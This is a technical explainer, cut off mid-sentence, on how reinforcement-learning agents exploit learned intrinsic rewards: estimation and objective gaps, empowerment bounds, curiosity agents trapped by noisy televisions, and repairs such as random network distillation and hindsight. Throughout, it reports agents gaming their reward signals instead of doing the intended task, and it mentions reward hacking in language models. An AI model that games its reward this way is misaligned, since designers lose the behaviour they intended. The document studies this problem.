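# How reinforcement learners exploit learned intrinsic rewards

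## Rewards computed by a learned model, and how they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the agent's policy, in modern systems usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write it as

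G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

In the simplest case the reward comes with the task: points in a game, or the distance a robot covers. Many tasks pay too rarely for this to work. If a maze gives one point at the exit and nothing anywhere else, an untrained agent that moves more or less at random has nothing to learn from until it stumbles on the exit. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls exploration under such sparse rewards highly inefficient for this reason. Designers respond by adding intrinsic reward, which is reward that the learning system computes itself. The usual recipe is a weighted sum, with the task's reward r^e, the intrinsic reward r^i and a coefficient β that sets how much the second one matters:

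r = r^e + β r^i

Some agents get no task reward at all and live on the intrinsic part.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning to 2004 work by Barto and colleagues. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes them as moving the source of reward from the environment into the agent, where a component called the critic computes it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) adds that this computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, not hidden facts about the environment.

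Adding a bonus to the task reward usually changes which policy is best. Lidayan and colleagues point out one exception, where the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) for some bounded function φ that scores states. These bonuses cancel along any path, so their discounted total depends only on the starting state. That total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Most intrinsic rewards lack this form and can permanently distract an agent from the task. For example, an agent rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly may stay in front of a blank wall, while one rewarded for prediction errors may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random.

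Very often a neural network, called a learned reward model, computes the intrinsic reward that the policy receives. This reward may represent surprise, resemblance to an expert, how easily one behaviour can be told from another, or the agent's control over its future. The second and third come from a discriminator, a classifier whose output is used as the reward. Discriminator rewards count as intrinsic even in imitation learning, where the expert's demonstrations come from outside, because the reward at each step comes from a network that learns alongside the policy, not from the task.

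*Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes the version used for learning skills. A single policy produces a family of behaviours, called skills, and a code z, given to the policy as an extra input, selects which one it performs. At the start of each episode, the system draws a code at random and gives it to the policy. The discriminator then receives some information about the episode, such as the states visited, and assigns a probability to each possible code. The policy's reward increases with the probability assigned to the code that was drawn. Meanwhile, the discriminator is trained by supervised learning to identify the code from the policy's behaviour.

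### Two gaps

Write r̂ for the network's output in some situation, m for the exact quantity that the network is meant to estimate, and w for what the designers wanted to pay for. Then

r̂ − w = (r̂ − m) + (m − w)

The first bracket is the estimation gap, the network's error in predicting its own target. The second is the objective gap, the difference between that target and what people actually wanted. The subtraction assumes a common scale, and nobody can measure w directly, so the equation is useful for classifying failures but not for calculation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models exploit their training rewards, treats the whole difference as one "proxy gap" (with the sign reversed). We separate the two parts because they need different fixes. More data or a larger network can shrink the estimation gap but not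 the objective gap, and a more accurate network may make the agent better at pursuing the wrong target.

Either gap can create a blind spot, a set of situations where the reward model gives a high reward although what the designers wanted is absent. An estimation gap does so where the network has seen little data and has to extrapolate. An objective gap does so even when the network is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute this second kind of blind spot to compression, in which a reward reduces a many-sided aim to a single number, so that very different behaviours get the same score and some of them are worthless.

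Training makes the policy more likely to end up in blind spots than chance alone would. The learning algorithm makes actions more probable when they receive more reward than expected, regardless of whether the surplus came from real success, a network error or a badly chosen target. Suppose that m is exactly 1 in each of a hundred states, and that the network's errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. The network is right on average, but a policy that settles in the highest-scoring state receives about 1.49, of which 0.49 is error. A policy can exploit an objective gap without any network error, because it only has to find the easiest behaviour that scores well. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a blind spot attracts the policy when a high score is easier to get there than by doing the task.

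It also matters whether the reward model is frozen or co-trained. Designers fix a frozen model before the policy trains on it, so its mistakes remain and the policy has all of training to find them. A co-trained model, such as the skill discriminator, keeps updating alongside the policy. It gets fresh data from wherever the policy has gone, so a mistake may disappear soon after the policy starts to exploit it. However, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and their evaluators can also adapt to each other in a way that stabilises a shared blind spot.

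### Entropy, mutual information and empowerment

Several of these rewards estimate an amount of information, so the exact quantity m has a definition that anyone can check. Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a random variable is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

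I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

Here H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once S is known.

Suppose an agent receives one of four codes with equal probability and then walks to a room. Code 1 leads to the kitchen, code 2 to the hall, and codes 3 and 4 both lead to the cellar. The code has 2 bits of entropy. Finding the agent in the kitchen or the hall identifies its code. Finding it in the cellar, which happens half the time, leaves two equally likely codes and so 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information between code and room is 1.5 bits. Strouse and colleagues convert mutual information into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to its power, which gives 2.83 here. The result is slightly below three because the agent does not use its three rooms equally.

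Empowerment applies mutual information to an agent's control over what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future state:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions A from the starting state s, and S′ is the resulting state. Belikov rewrites the information as H(S′|s) − H(S′|A, s). The first term is large when many different futures can occur. The second, which is subtracted, is large when the future stays unpredictable even after the actions are known. Throwing a die scores zero because the outcome varies but the agent can't control it. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, and Mohamed and Rezende show that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within its horizon. If it can reach three rooms, its empowerment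 is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The definition leaves some choices open, including the horizon. Belikov gives an example in which an agent twice chooses 0 or 1, sees only zeros along the way, and at the end sees whether its two choices differed. Neither choice alone carries information about the next observation, but together they carry 1 bit about the final one. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment would therefore receive no reward here, even if the empowerment were computed exactly.

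*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) defines potential empowerment as the maximum control an agent could have from a given place, and effective empowerment as the information that a particular set of skills transmits when started there. It also replaces fixed action sequences with skills that react to events along the way, and measures the future state at a random stopping time whose distribution depends on the discount factor. In the paper's example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, a policy that seeks potential empowerment walks to the top and stays there, while skills with high effective empowerment run down from the top in different directions. In the house with three rooms, potential empowerment is 1.58 bits and the effective empowerment of the four codes is 1.5 bits.

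### The variational lower bound

Exact computation of these quantities is out of reach in any large world. The standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, enumerates states and action sequences, and its cost grows exponentially with the horizon. Learning systems therefore use a bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003. Its derivation takes three lines. Start by writing mutual information as an average over codes and the states they lead to:

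I(Z; S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

The system knows p(z), since the designers chose how to draw the codes. It does not know the true posterior p(z|s), the probability that code z was in force given that the agent turned up in state s. So put a classifier q(z|s) in its place and keep track of the difference:

log p(z|s) = log q(z|s) + log [p(z|s) / q(z|s)]

Averaging gives

I(Z; S) = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] + E[KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))]

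The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged over the states visited. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Dropping it leaves a variational lower bound, a computable quantity that in expectation never exceeds the true mutual information:

E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] ≤ I(Z; S)

The shortfall equals the average divergence between the true posterior and q, as *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) states for the general case. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Soelch and colleagues (2017) derive the same shortfall for an empowerment estimator, with actions in place of codes. Mohamed and Rezende note that the environment's transition probabilities enter the bound only through the average,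 so the agent can estimate the bound from its own experience without a model of the environment.

The quantity inside the average, log q(z|s) − log p(z), is the reward in skill learning. With N equally likely codes, the reward is zero if the discriminator spreads its probability evenly, and log₂ N if it is always certain and right. In the house, a discriminator with the correct posterior gives 2 bits in the kitchen or the hall and 1 bit in the cellar, which averages to the true 1.5. If the discriminator instead gives code 3 a probability of 0.9 and code 4 a probability of 0.1 in the cellar, an episode with code 3 earns about 1.85 bits instead of the correct 1, and an episode with code 4 gets a reward of −1.32. The average over all four codes drops to 1.13 bits, and the missing 0.37 is the average divergence. Individual rewards can be far too high, but making the reward too high for one code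 makes it too low for another, and because of the logarithm, the second error lowers the average more than the first raises it.

The inequality holds for every policy and every classifier q, even a badly trained or frozen skill discriminator, as long as the samples come from the current policy. The expected score therefore cannot exceed the true mutual information, and the estimation gap can lower the policy's average reward but cannot raise it. Strouse and colleagues describe the resulting harm. The discriminator has not been trained on unfamiliar states, so its score there falls far below the true value, and the low reward drives the policy back to familiar states even when its skills are perfectly distinct in the new ones.

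The guarantee holds only if the outputs of q are probabilities that sum to one over the codes and the codes follow the distribution p(z) used in the reward. The average must also be taken over fresh samples, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples can score above the true value on them. The guarantee does not cover discriminators in general. A skill discriminator and its policy both do better when the discriminator identifies the codes correctly, whereas in adversarial imitation the policy is rewarded when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's.

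A high expected score in skill learning therefore reflects real information. The objective gap remains, because that information may be trivial. A robot finger that can stop at any of 1,024 distinguishable positions within one millimetre transmits 10 bits, while a robot that can walk reliably to any of four rooms transmits 2. The bound holds in both cases, but the finger scores much higher. Belikov describes an agent with a notebook whose information reward is highest when it fills the pages with random symbols. Skills that differ only in such trivial ways are common enough in practice to have a name, degenerate skills.

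*The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, analyses how much an agent's information helps if it later receives an unknown reward function and can pick its best skill for it. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and random rewards that favour no state over another, the expected return of the best skill grows at least in proportion to the information. Even there, more information does not always mean more return. A starting state with two destinations that the agent reaches reliably can carry more information than one with three that it reaches less reliably, yet lead to a lower return. In continuous worlds the connection can fail altogether, as it did with the robot finger. For any number of skills and any distance, however small, there is a world in which all the skills end up within that distance of one another and remain perfectly distinguishable. As the number of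 skills grows, empowerment rises without limit, while the benefit for any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero.

### What a second network changes

The bound applies to skills that the agent has actually run from a given starting state. An agent that seeks states of high empowerment needs an estimate of empowerment for every state it passes through, but it cannot stop at each one to try all its skills. The usual solution is an empowerment critic, a second network that estimates empowerment at a state and whose output serves as the reward.

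Mohamed and Rezende built an early reward of this kind by fitting a network to the classifier's scores with a squared-error loss. In grid worlds of at most 400 states, where they could compute empowerment exactly, the approximate values tracked the true ones closely, with a correlation of 1.00 in a world of two rooms. In larger worlds there is no exact figure to compare with. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, use a network that predicts the total score a skill will collect, and reward the agent with the average prediction over eight randomly drawn skills. In theory, this reward inherits the whole chain of inequalities, in which the average skill value is at most the effective empowerment, which is at most the potential empowerment.

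The first link needs the predicted values to be exact. A squared-error loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so it does not push the critic toward underestimating, which would be the safer error. Where the agent has rarely or never started its skills, the critic extrapolates from other states. *Scaling Empowered Agents* acknowledges in its appendix that the assumptions behind its guarantee do not hold when neural networks approximate the quantities involved. The hundred-state calculation then applies in full, with a policy being trained to find the state that the critic overrates most. Such an overestimate is corrected only if the agent runs its skills from that state and the critic learns from the lower result.

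## Curious agents and the television in the maze

The idea of rewarding an agent for surprise predates the 2004 work by Barto and colleagues. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed a system of two neural networks, a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts what the agent will observe after each one. The world model learns to make its prediction error small, while the controller receives that error as reward and so learns to make it large. The controller gets little reward in a familiar place because the model predicts well there. In an unfamiliar place, the error starts high and falls as the model learns, until the controller can get more reward elsewhere.

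The world model is therefore a reward model trained alongside the agent, and its training keeps the agent moving only where it reduces the prediction error. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, concedes that the original scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumes" that it will. The error stays high where the surroundings are random or where they are regular but too complicated for the model. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber warned that the controller would concentrate on inherently unpredictable parts of the environment, and he proposed rewarding improvements in the predictions instead. In what later became the standard illustration, described by Schmidhuber (2019) in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, an agent might get stuck in front of a television showing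 white noise because the noise never becomes predictable.

### Features that should ignore noise

Almost everything an agent sees through a camera is noisy at the level of pixels. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels stays curious about the leaves forever. They wanted a reward that responds to things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car, but not to leaves.

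Their solution was to measure the error in learned features instead of pixels. An encoder φ turns each image into a list of 288 numbers. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action the agent took in between. The encoder and the inverse model train together on this guessing task. A forward model then takes φ(sₜ) and the action and produces a forecast φ̂(sₜ₊₁) of the next features. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the forecast and the actual features, times a constant:

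rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The position of a leaf doesn't help determine whether the agent turned left or walked forward, so training doesn't reward the encoder for recording it. If the encoder leaves it out, it can't add to the distance. But training doesn't force the encoder to leave it out, so it could still add to the distance.

Pathak and colleagues tested curious agents in a nine-room maze in VizDoom, a research platform built on the game Doom. They replaced 40% of each agent's image with white noise and started it about 270 steps from the goal. The agent that predicted learned features still achieved a perfect score. The agent that predicted pixels had solved the same maze without the noise, but did much worse with it.

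However, the noise in this test changed regardless of what the agent did. The argument for ignoring noise doesn't cover noise that the agent can trigger, such as a television with a remote control. To infer whether the agent pressed the button, the inverse model has to compare the picture before and after, so the encoder has to record something about the picture. The forward model must then predict features of a randomly chosen picture.

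### The experiment

For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-physics tasks (a four-legged walker and a juggling game), a two-player version of Pong, and two versions of a 3D maze. In most of them, the agents received only the curiosity reward. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can get a high score just by staying alive.

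Burda and colleagues compared several kinds of features and concentrated on two, those from Pathak's inverse model and those from an encoder with random weights that was never trained. Agents with inverse-model features scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels during a large training run. They suggest that curiosity is a fairly good guide to the score because designers lay out their games so that progress brings new sights. In Breakout, for example, knocking out bricks creates unfamiliar patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. In some games, however, the curious agent did worse than random play.

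The researchers had not seen agents drawn to random noise in any of these games, so they built a nine-room maze to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, look left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It earns a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With the curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

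Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. But when training ran long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

Many later accounts leave out that last result. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) report in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent in the experiment "learns to switch channels forever". In a popular version, *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) write that a surprise-driven agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. Lidayan and colleagues also describe an agent that gets stuck watching. Permanent capture is a prediction of the thought experiment, whereas Burda and colleagues measured a long delay, followed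 by success in some but not all runs. Their agents also had the goal reward to draw them away from the television, and an agent driven only by curiosity would have had less reason to leave.

### Why a perfect model still pays

The general form of the reward in this study is the surprisal −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened next. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. When the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, the surprisal reduces to the squared distance, up to constants.

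Suppose the television has ten channels, and each press of the button shows one of them at random with equal probability. A perfect model knows this and gives each channel a probability of 1/10. Every press then pays

−ln(1/10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats

and the thousandth press pays as much as the first. Compare a corridor that pays 5 nats on the first visit and half as much on each later one, because the model is learning what it looks like. However often the agent returns, the corridor pays no more than 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 nats in total. Five presses pay 11.5. The corridor is worth more than a press on the first two visits and less from the third visit onward.

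A large maze has other corridors, each with its own 10 nats, but the agent must cross familiar rooms that give almost no reward to reach them. If the walk takes ten steps, ten presses would have given 23 nats in the same time.

The network's probabilities in this example are exactly right and it has nothing left to learn, yet the agent keeps receiving reward. The fault is an objective gap, because the designers wanted to reward useful discoveries. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the extra return an ideal learner can expect from what it has observed. By this measure, observing an empty part of the maze has some value because it narrows the search for the goal, while watching the television has none.

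The average surprisal splits into two parts. If p now stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, then

E[−ln q] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is irreducible noise, and the divergence KL(p ‖ q) is what the model could still learn. Curiosity is an unusual reward because its designers hope to reward the network's errors, as long as those errors are shrinking. In the corridor, the divergence dominates and fades with experience. At the television, a perfect model has reduced the divergence to zero, but the agent still receives reward from the entropy.

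Whether the agent stays there for good depends on the weight β given to curiosity. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth 2.30β/(1 − 0.99), or about 230β. Reaching the goal every 100 steps, and going back to the start each time, is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99²⁰⁰ + …, or about 0.58, ignoring any curiosity reward along the way. Pressing the button is therefore the better policy if β is above roughly 0.0025, and walking to the goal is better if β is below that. But the agent can only learn that the goal is better after finding it, and until then the television may still look like the best option. This would produce the long delay and then success in some runs that Burda and colleagues observed, although they did not test this explanation.

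### Weak models and hidden causes

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or an incomplete view of the environment can trap a curious agent even without true randomness.

If the ten channels follow a fixed order produced by a complicated formula, the next channel is fully determined and the true entropy is zero. A model that cannot work out the formula can do no better than give each channel a probability of 1/10, so its average loss is still 2.30 nats per press. All of this loss is now an estimation gap, which a better network would close.

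If the order depends on a counter inside the television, outside the camera's view, then all ten channels are equally likely given what the agent observes, and a larger network won't help. The agent needs another sensor, or a memory from which it can reconstruct the counter. Burda and colleagues took a small step in this direction by giving their networks the last four frames instead of one. These televisions all give the agent the same reward, so we can't tell the cases apart from its behaviour, even though they need different fixes.

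Savinov and colleagues came across a weak-model trap by accident. They trained agents with Pathak's reward in randomly generated mazes in DMLab, a 3D research environment whose standard actions include firing a gadget that marks the walls. In the harder mazes, the agents fired until they ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap remark that the marks should be predictable in theory, but predicting them seems to take more physics than the model could learn.

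Removing the gadget did not solve the problem. With no task reward, the curious agents visited 87 map cells without the gadget, compared with 217 for an agent that received no reward and so moved at random. With the gadget, the counts were 72 and 191. Videos showed the curious agents lingering near walls with varied textures, and Savinov and colleagues suspect that the view changes most from one step to the next when a wall is close. Coverage rose early in training before it fell, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the agents explored well.

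### Pong without an opponent

Curiosity can also lead an agent away from the task even when there is no randomness. Burda and colleagues found that games of ordinary Atari Pong grew longer while the score levelled off, which they take as a sign that the agent was maximising bounces instead of points.

In the next experiment, curiosity-driven players controlled both paddles. The two players shared the first layers of one network, and each had its own outputs. Neither was trying to win, and the rallies eventually became so long that the Atari emulator broke. It began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the players' actions, and the policy collapsed. Nothing in the results suggests that the players were aiming for the broken screen, although it looks rather like the noisy television. Simply keeping the ball in play took them to a part of the program that ordinary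 games don't reach.

Burda and colleagues count the rallies as a success because the agents learned to return the ball without being taught. If the goal is an agent that wins, the same behaviour shows a gap between the intrinsic reward and that goal.

### More televisions

The maze with the television is a single environment, so a second test by Savinov and colleagues is useful. They filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. In some versions, a special action switched the screen to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs. In others, the screen showed random pixels, which changed either at every step or only when the agent used the special action. Agents received 10 points each time they reached the goal and had two minutes to reach it as often as they could. They sometimes started in the same room as the goal in the easier mazes, but never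 in the harder ones. The table gives average scores over 30 runs for an agent trained only on the task reward and for one that also received Pathak's curiosity reward.

| Television | Easier mazes, plain | Easier mazes, curious | Harder mazes, plain | Harder mazes, curious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| 3 pictures | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 pictures | 10.9 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
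| 30 pictures | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Noise at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Noise on action | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The results from the easier mazes are weak evidence about curiosity, because the plain agent, which gets no reward for surprise, also lost more than half its score. The television hides a quarter of the view, which evidently makes the task harder for both agents. The harder mazes are more informative because the plain agent's score changed much less there, while the curious agent went from somewhat ahead of it to behind it in every version. The initial lead is uncertain because the runs varied widely, and the final difference is small in the version with noise on action.

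Two results don't fit the simple explanation. Noise outside its control also hurt the curious agent, although Pathak's features had passed a similar test in VizDoom. The number of pictures also made no clear difference in the harder mazes. Under surprisal, 30 pictures should give about three times as much reward as 3, since ln 30 is 3.40 and ln 3 is 1.10. With squared distance, the best forecast is the average of all the pictures' features, and the reward depends on how far the pictures lie from that average. If the pictures all differ equally from one another, this squared distance is proportional to 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of pictures, so going from 3 to 30 raises it by only 45%. This may be why a television with three channels hurt the agent as much as one with thirty.

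Savinov and colleagues built these tests to evaluate their own reward, which compares the present with the past instead of predicting the future. The agent stores observations in a memory that it clears after every episode. A network estimates whether the current view is within a few steps of something in memory, and the agent earns a bonus only if it isn't. A new channel is one press away from the old one, so it should earn nothing. In the harder mazes, this agent scored 24.7 without a television and between 7.4 and 13.8 with one. It beat the plain and curious agents in every version, but the television still reduced its score by at least 44%.

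The television's attraction probably doesn't explain all of that loss. For comparison, the researchers also trained an agent that earned its bonus for visiting new squares on the map, as measured by its true coordinates. What the television shows can't affect that bonus, yet this agent's score in the harder mazes also fell by about a third, from 54.3 to around 35.

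## Repairs to curiosity and the traps that remained

To ignore a random television, a curious agent would need a reward that depends only on the divergence KL(p ‖ q), which its model can still reduce by learning, and not on the entropy. But each step produces a single error that contains both, and the agent can't separate them. Some researchers have therefore given the network a prediction target that contains no randomness, while others have tried to estimate the noise and subtract it.

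### A target without randomness

Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov introduced random network distillation in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two networks, which both take the new observation s′ as input. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output, and its remaining error is the reward:

rⁱ = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

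The target's output is arbitrary, but it is always the same for the same observation. In a familiar room the error is small because the predictor has already trained on that view. The predictor does not predict the next observation, so a random order of events adds no error. If a television has ten channels, the predictor learns the right output for each of the ten pictures and the reward fades.

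This works only if the pictures repeat. A screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, has 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The reward then fades only if the predictor learns to match the target on noise in general. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023) that the predictor may never learn this if the noise is diffuse enough.

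Unfamiliar events can also trap an agent in environments with little noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a hazardous dungeon, the 2018 agents kept returning to dangerous objects once they had collected all the points they reliably could. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov suggested that the predictor's error stays high for such moments because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the network measures unfamiliarity correctly, and the problem is an objective gap, because jumping over the same skull again brings the agent no closer to new rooms.

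### Disagreement and predicted variance

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed ensemble disagreement in 2019. The agent trains several forward models f₁, f₂, … from different starting weights, and its reward is the variance of their predictions:

rⁱ = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)]

In a new corridor the models' predictions differ, so the reward is high, and it falls as they all learn what the corridor looks like. None of the models can predict the next picture on the television, but training on squared error pushes them all towards the same average picture, so their predictions agree and the reward falls there too. The method needs several models instead of one, and Jarrett and colleagues add that the models often settle on the same outputs too early, which would end the reward before the agent has finished exploring.

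Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, used one network with two outputs. The first is a forecast μ̂ of the next observation. The second is a forecast of the variance of each pixel, collected in a matrix Σ̂. The reward subtracts the second from the squared error of the first:

rⁱ = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η Tr(Σ̂)

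Here Tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the predicted variances, and η sets how much of that sum to subtract. The result is called an aleatoric mapping agent, after the statistical term for uncertainty that more data cannot remove.

The network learns the variances from its own errors. For a single pixel with squared error e² and predicted variance v, training minimises the average of

e²/v + λ log v

The first term favours a large predicted variance v where errors are large, and the second penalises a large v everywhere. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = E[e²]/λ. With λ = 1 and η = 1, a fully trained network therefore gives zero average intrinsic reward at the television, while a smaller λ makes v overestimate the noise. However, v fits all remaining error, including error that more training would remove.

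### Noise that the agent causes

Researchers had generally assumed that random network distillation was safe from noisy televisions, and earlier tests had shown that ensembles were too. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested both with noise that the agent triggers itself. They first used MiniGrid, a grid of rooms and doors that the agent observes as symbols, in layouts of four and six rooms. Choosing the action "done" filled about half of the next observation with random values and had no other effect. Over five runs per method, agents rewarded for plain prediction error and agents using random network distillation both explored far less with this television than without it. The ensembles and the aleatoric mapping agents kept exploring.

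The ensembles failed in the next test. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The agents received only intrinsic reward. Random network distillation, ensembles and Pathak's learned features all proved vulnerable, and only the aleatoric mapping agents continued to do well. When random pixels replaced the photographs in Mario, the ensembles did considerably worse. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that both older methods fail when the trap contains many new pictures. The ensembles may fail because each random picture becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the models keep extrapolating from inputs they have never seen.

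The television can still trap an agent that uses the new method if the noise estimate is badly tuned. In MiniGrid with λ = 0.1, one of the 16 parallel copies of the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. The counts fell to 85 and 5 with λ = 1, and to 44 and 3 with λ = 10. In Mario, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the distance covered with the television from 715 to 451, although the distance without it rose from 616 to 1,092.

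The failure of λ = 1 in MiniGrid is odd, since the predicted variance should be correct at that value. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute it to the sparse observations, which made the network predict too little uncertainty. Clipping may also have contributed. In MiniGrid they set negative rewards to zero to compensate for overestimates of the noise. This removes the negative rewards from steps where the error is below the predicted noise but keeps the positive rewards from steps where it is above, so the average reward at the television is positive even when the noise estimate is correct. Setting λ = 0.1 hides this problem because it makes the network overestimate the noise.

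The Atari game Bank Heist contains a trap that researchers did not add. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and banks reappear in random places whenever the car moves to a new maze. The player can also drop dynamite, which is hard to predict. Agents using Pathak's features learned to drive in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of the work, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found that the car covered much less of the maze once this behaviour began. The game score still rose, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. When the researchers subtracted predicted variance using the same features, the car covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

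### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues reward the agent for outcomes it can't explain in hindsight, instead of outcomes it couldn't predict. They motivate this change with a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can explain it afterwards, because the die must have shown one to five. A player who already knows the rules has nothing to learn from further bets.

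A network called the generator looks at the state x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a vector z that should contain only the luck involved. A second network f then reconstructs the outcome from x, a and z. The full reward is the average of

‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖²/κ + log [p(z|x, a)/p(z)]

with κ setting the balance. Without the second term, the generator could simply copy the outcome into z, and the reward would vanish before the agent had explored anything. The second term penalises any information in z about the state and action. A third network, again called a critic, estimates this penalty by comparing the true z with others from the same batch.

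Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent that predicts its own learned features of future observations. They first tested it in a small maze where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 square around itself and has to pass four movable blocks. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, the hindsight version and random network distillation all got past all four. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two. When doing nothing filled the agent's view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore repeatedly chose to do nothing, and random network distillation also did badly. The hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise.

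Hindsight also helped in Montezuma's Revenge when the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With intrinsic reward alone, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. The hindsight agent also scored far higher in Bank Heist, but that result is harder to interpret. Jarrett and colleagues used the game score to measure exploration, and the earlier experiments had shown that the score can rise when an agent is caught in the trap.

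Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that traps may remain if the vector z is too small to hold all the randomness, because the rest stays in the reconstruction error. They set z to 256 numbers in every experiment without tuning its size. If z instead leaks information that is predictable from the state and action, the reward fades too early and no longer drives the agent to explore. They checked for leaks in Montezuma's Revenge by training separate networks to predict the outcome. With random repeats, a network given only z did worst, one given the state and action did better, and one given all three did best. They conclude that some leakage occurs but that the penalty removes much of it. With batches of 32, the critic's estimate of the leakage can't exceed log₂ 32, or 5 bits, even if z leaks more.

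### Paying for improvement

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its model's predictions. The simplest version measures the model's error on an observation, trains the model on that observation, and rewards the agent with the difference between the errors before and after training. But a single training step can also reduce the error on a random picture, by pulling the prediction towards that picture. The agent then gets a reward even though the model has learned nothing useful, since the next picture will be different.

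*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a version called learning-progress monitoring, which measures improvement on fresh observations. The agent updates its forward model at intervals. A second network g estimates how large the previous version's error would have been for a given observation o and action a. The reward is

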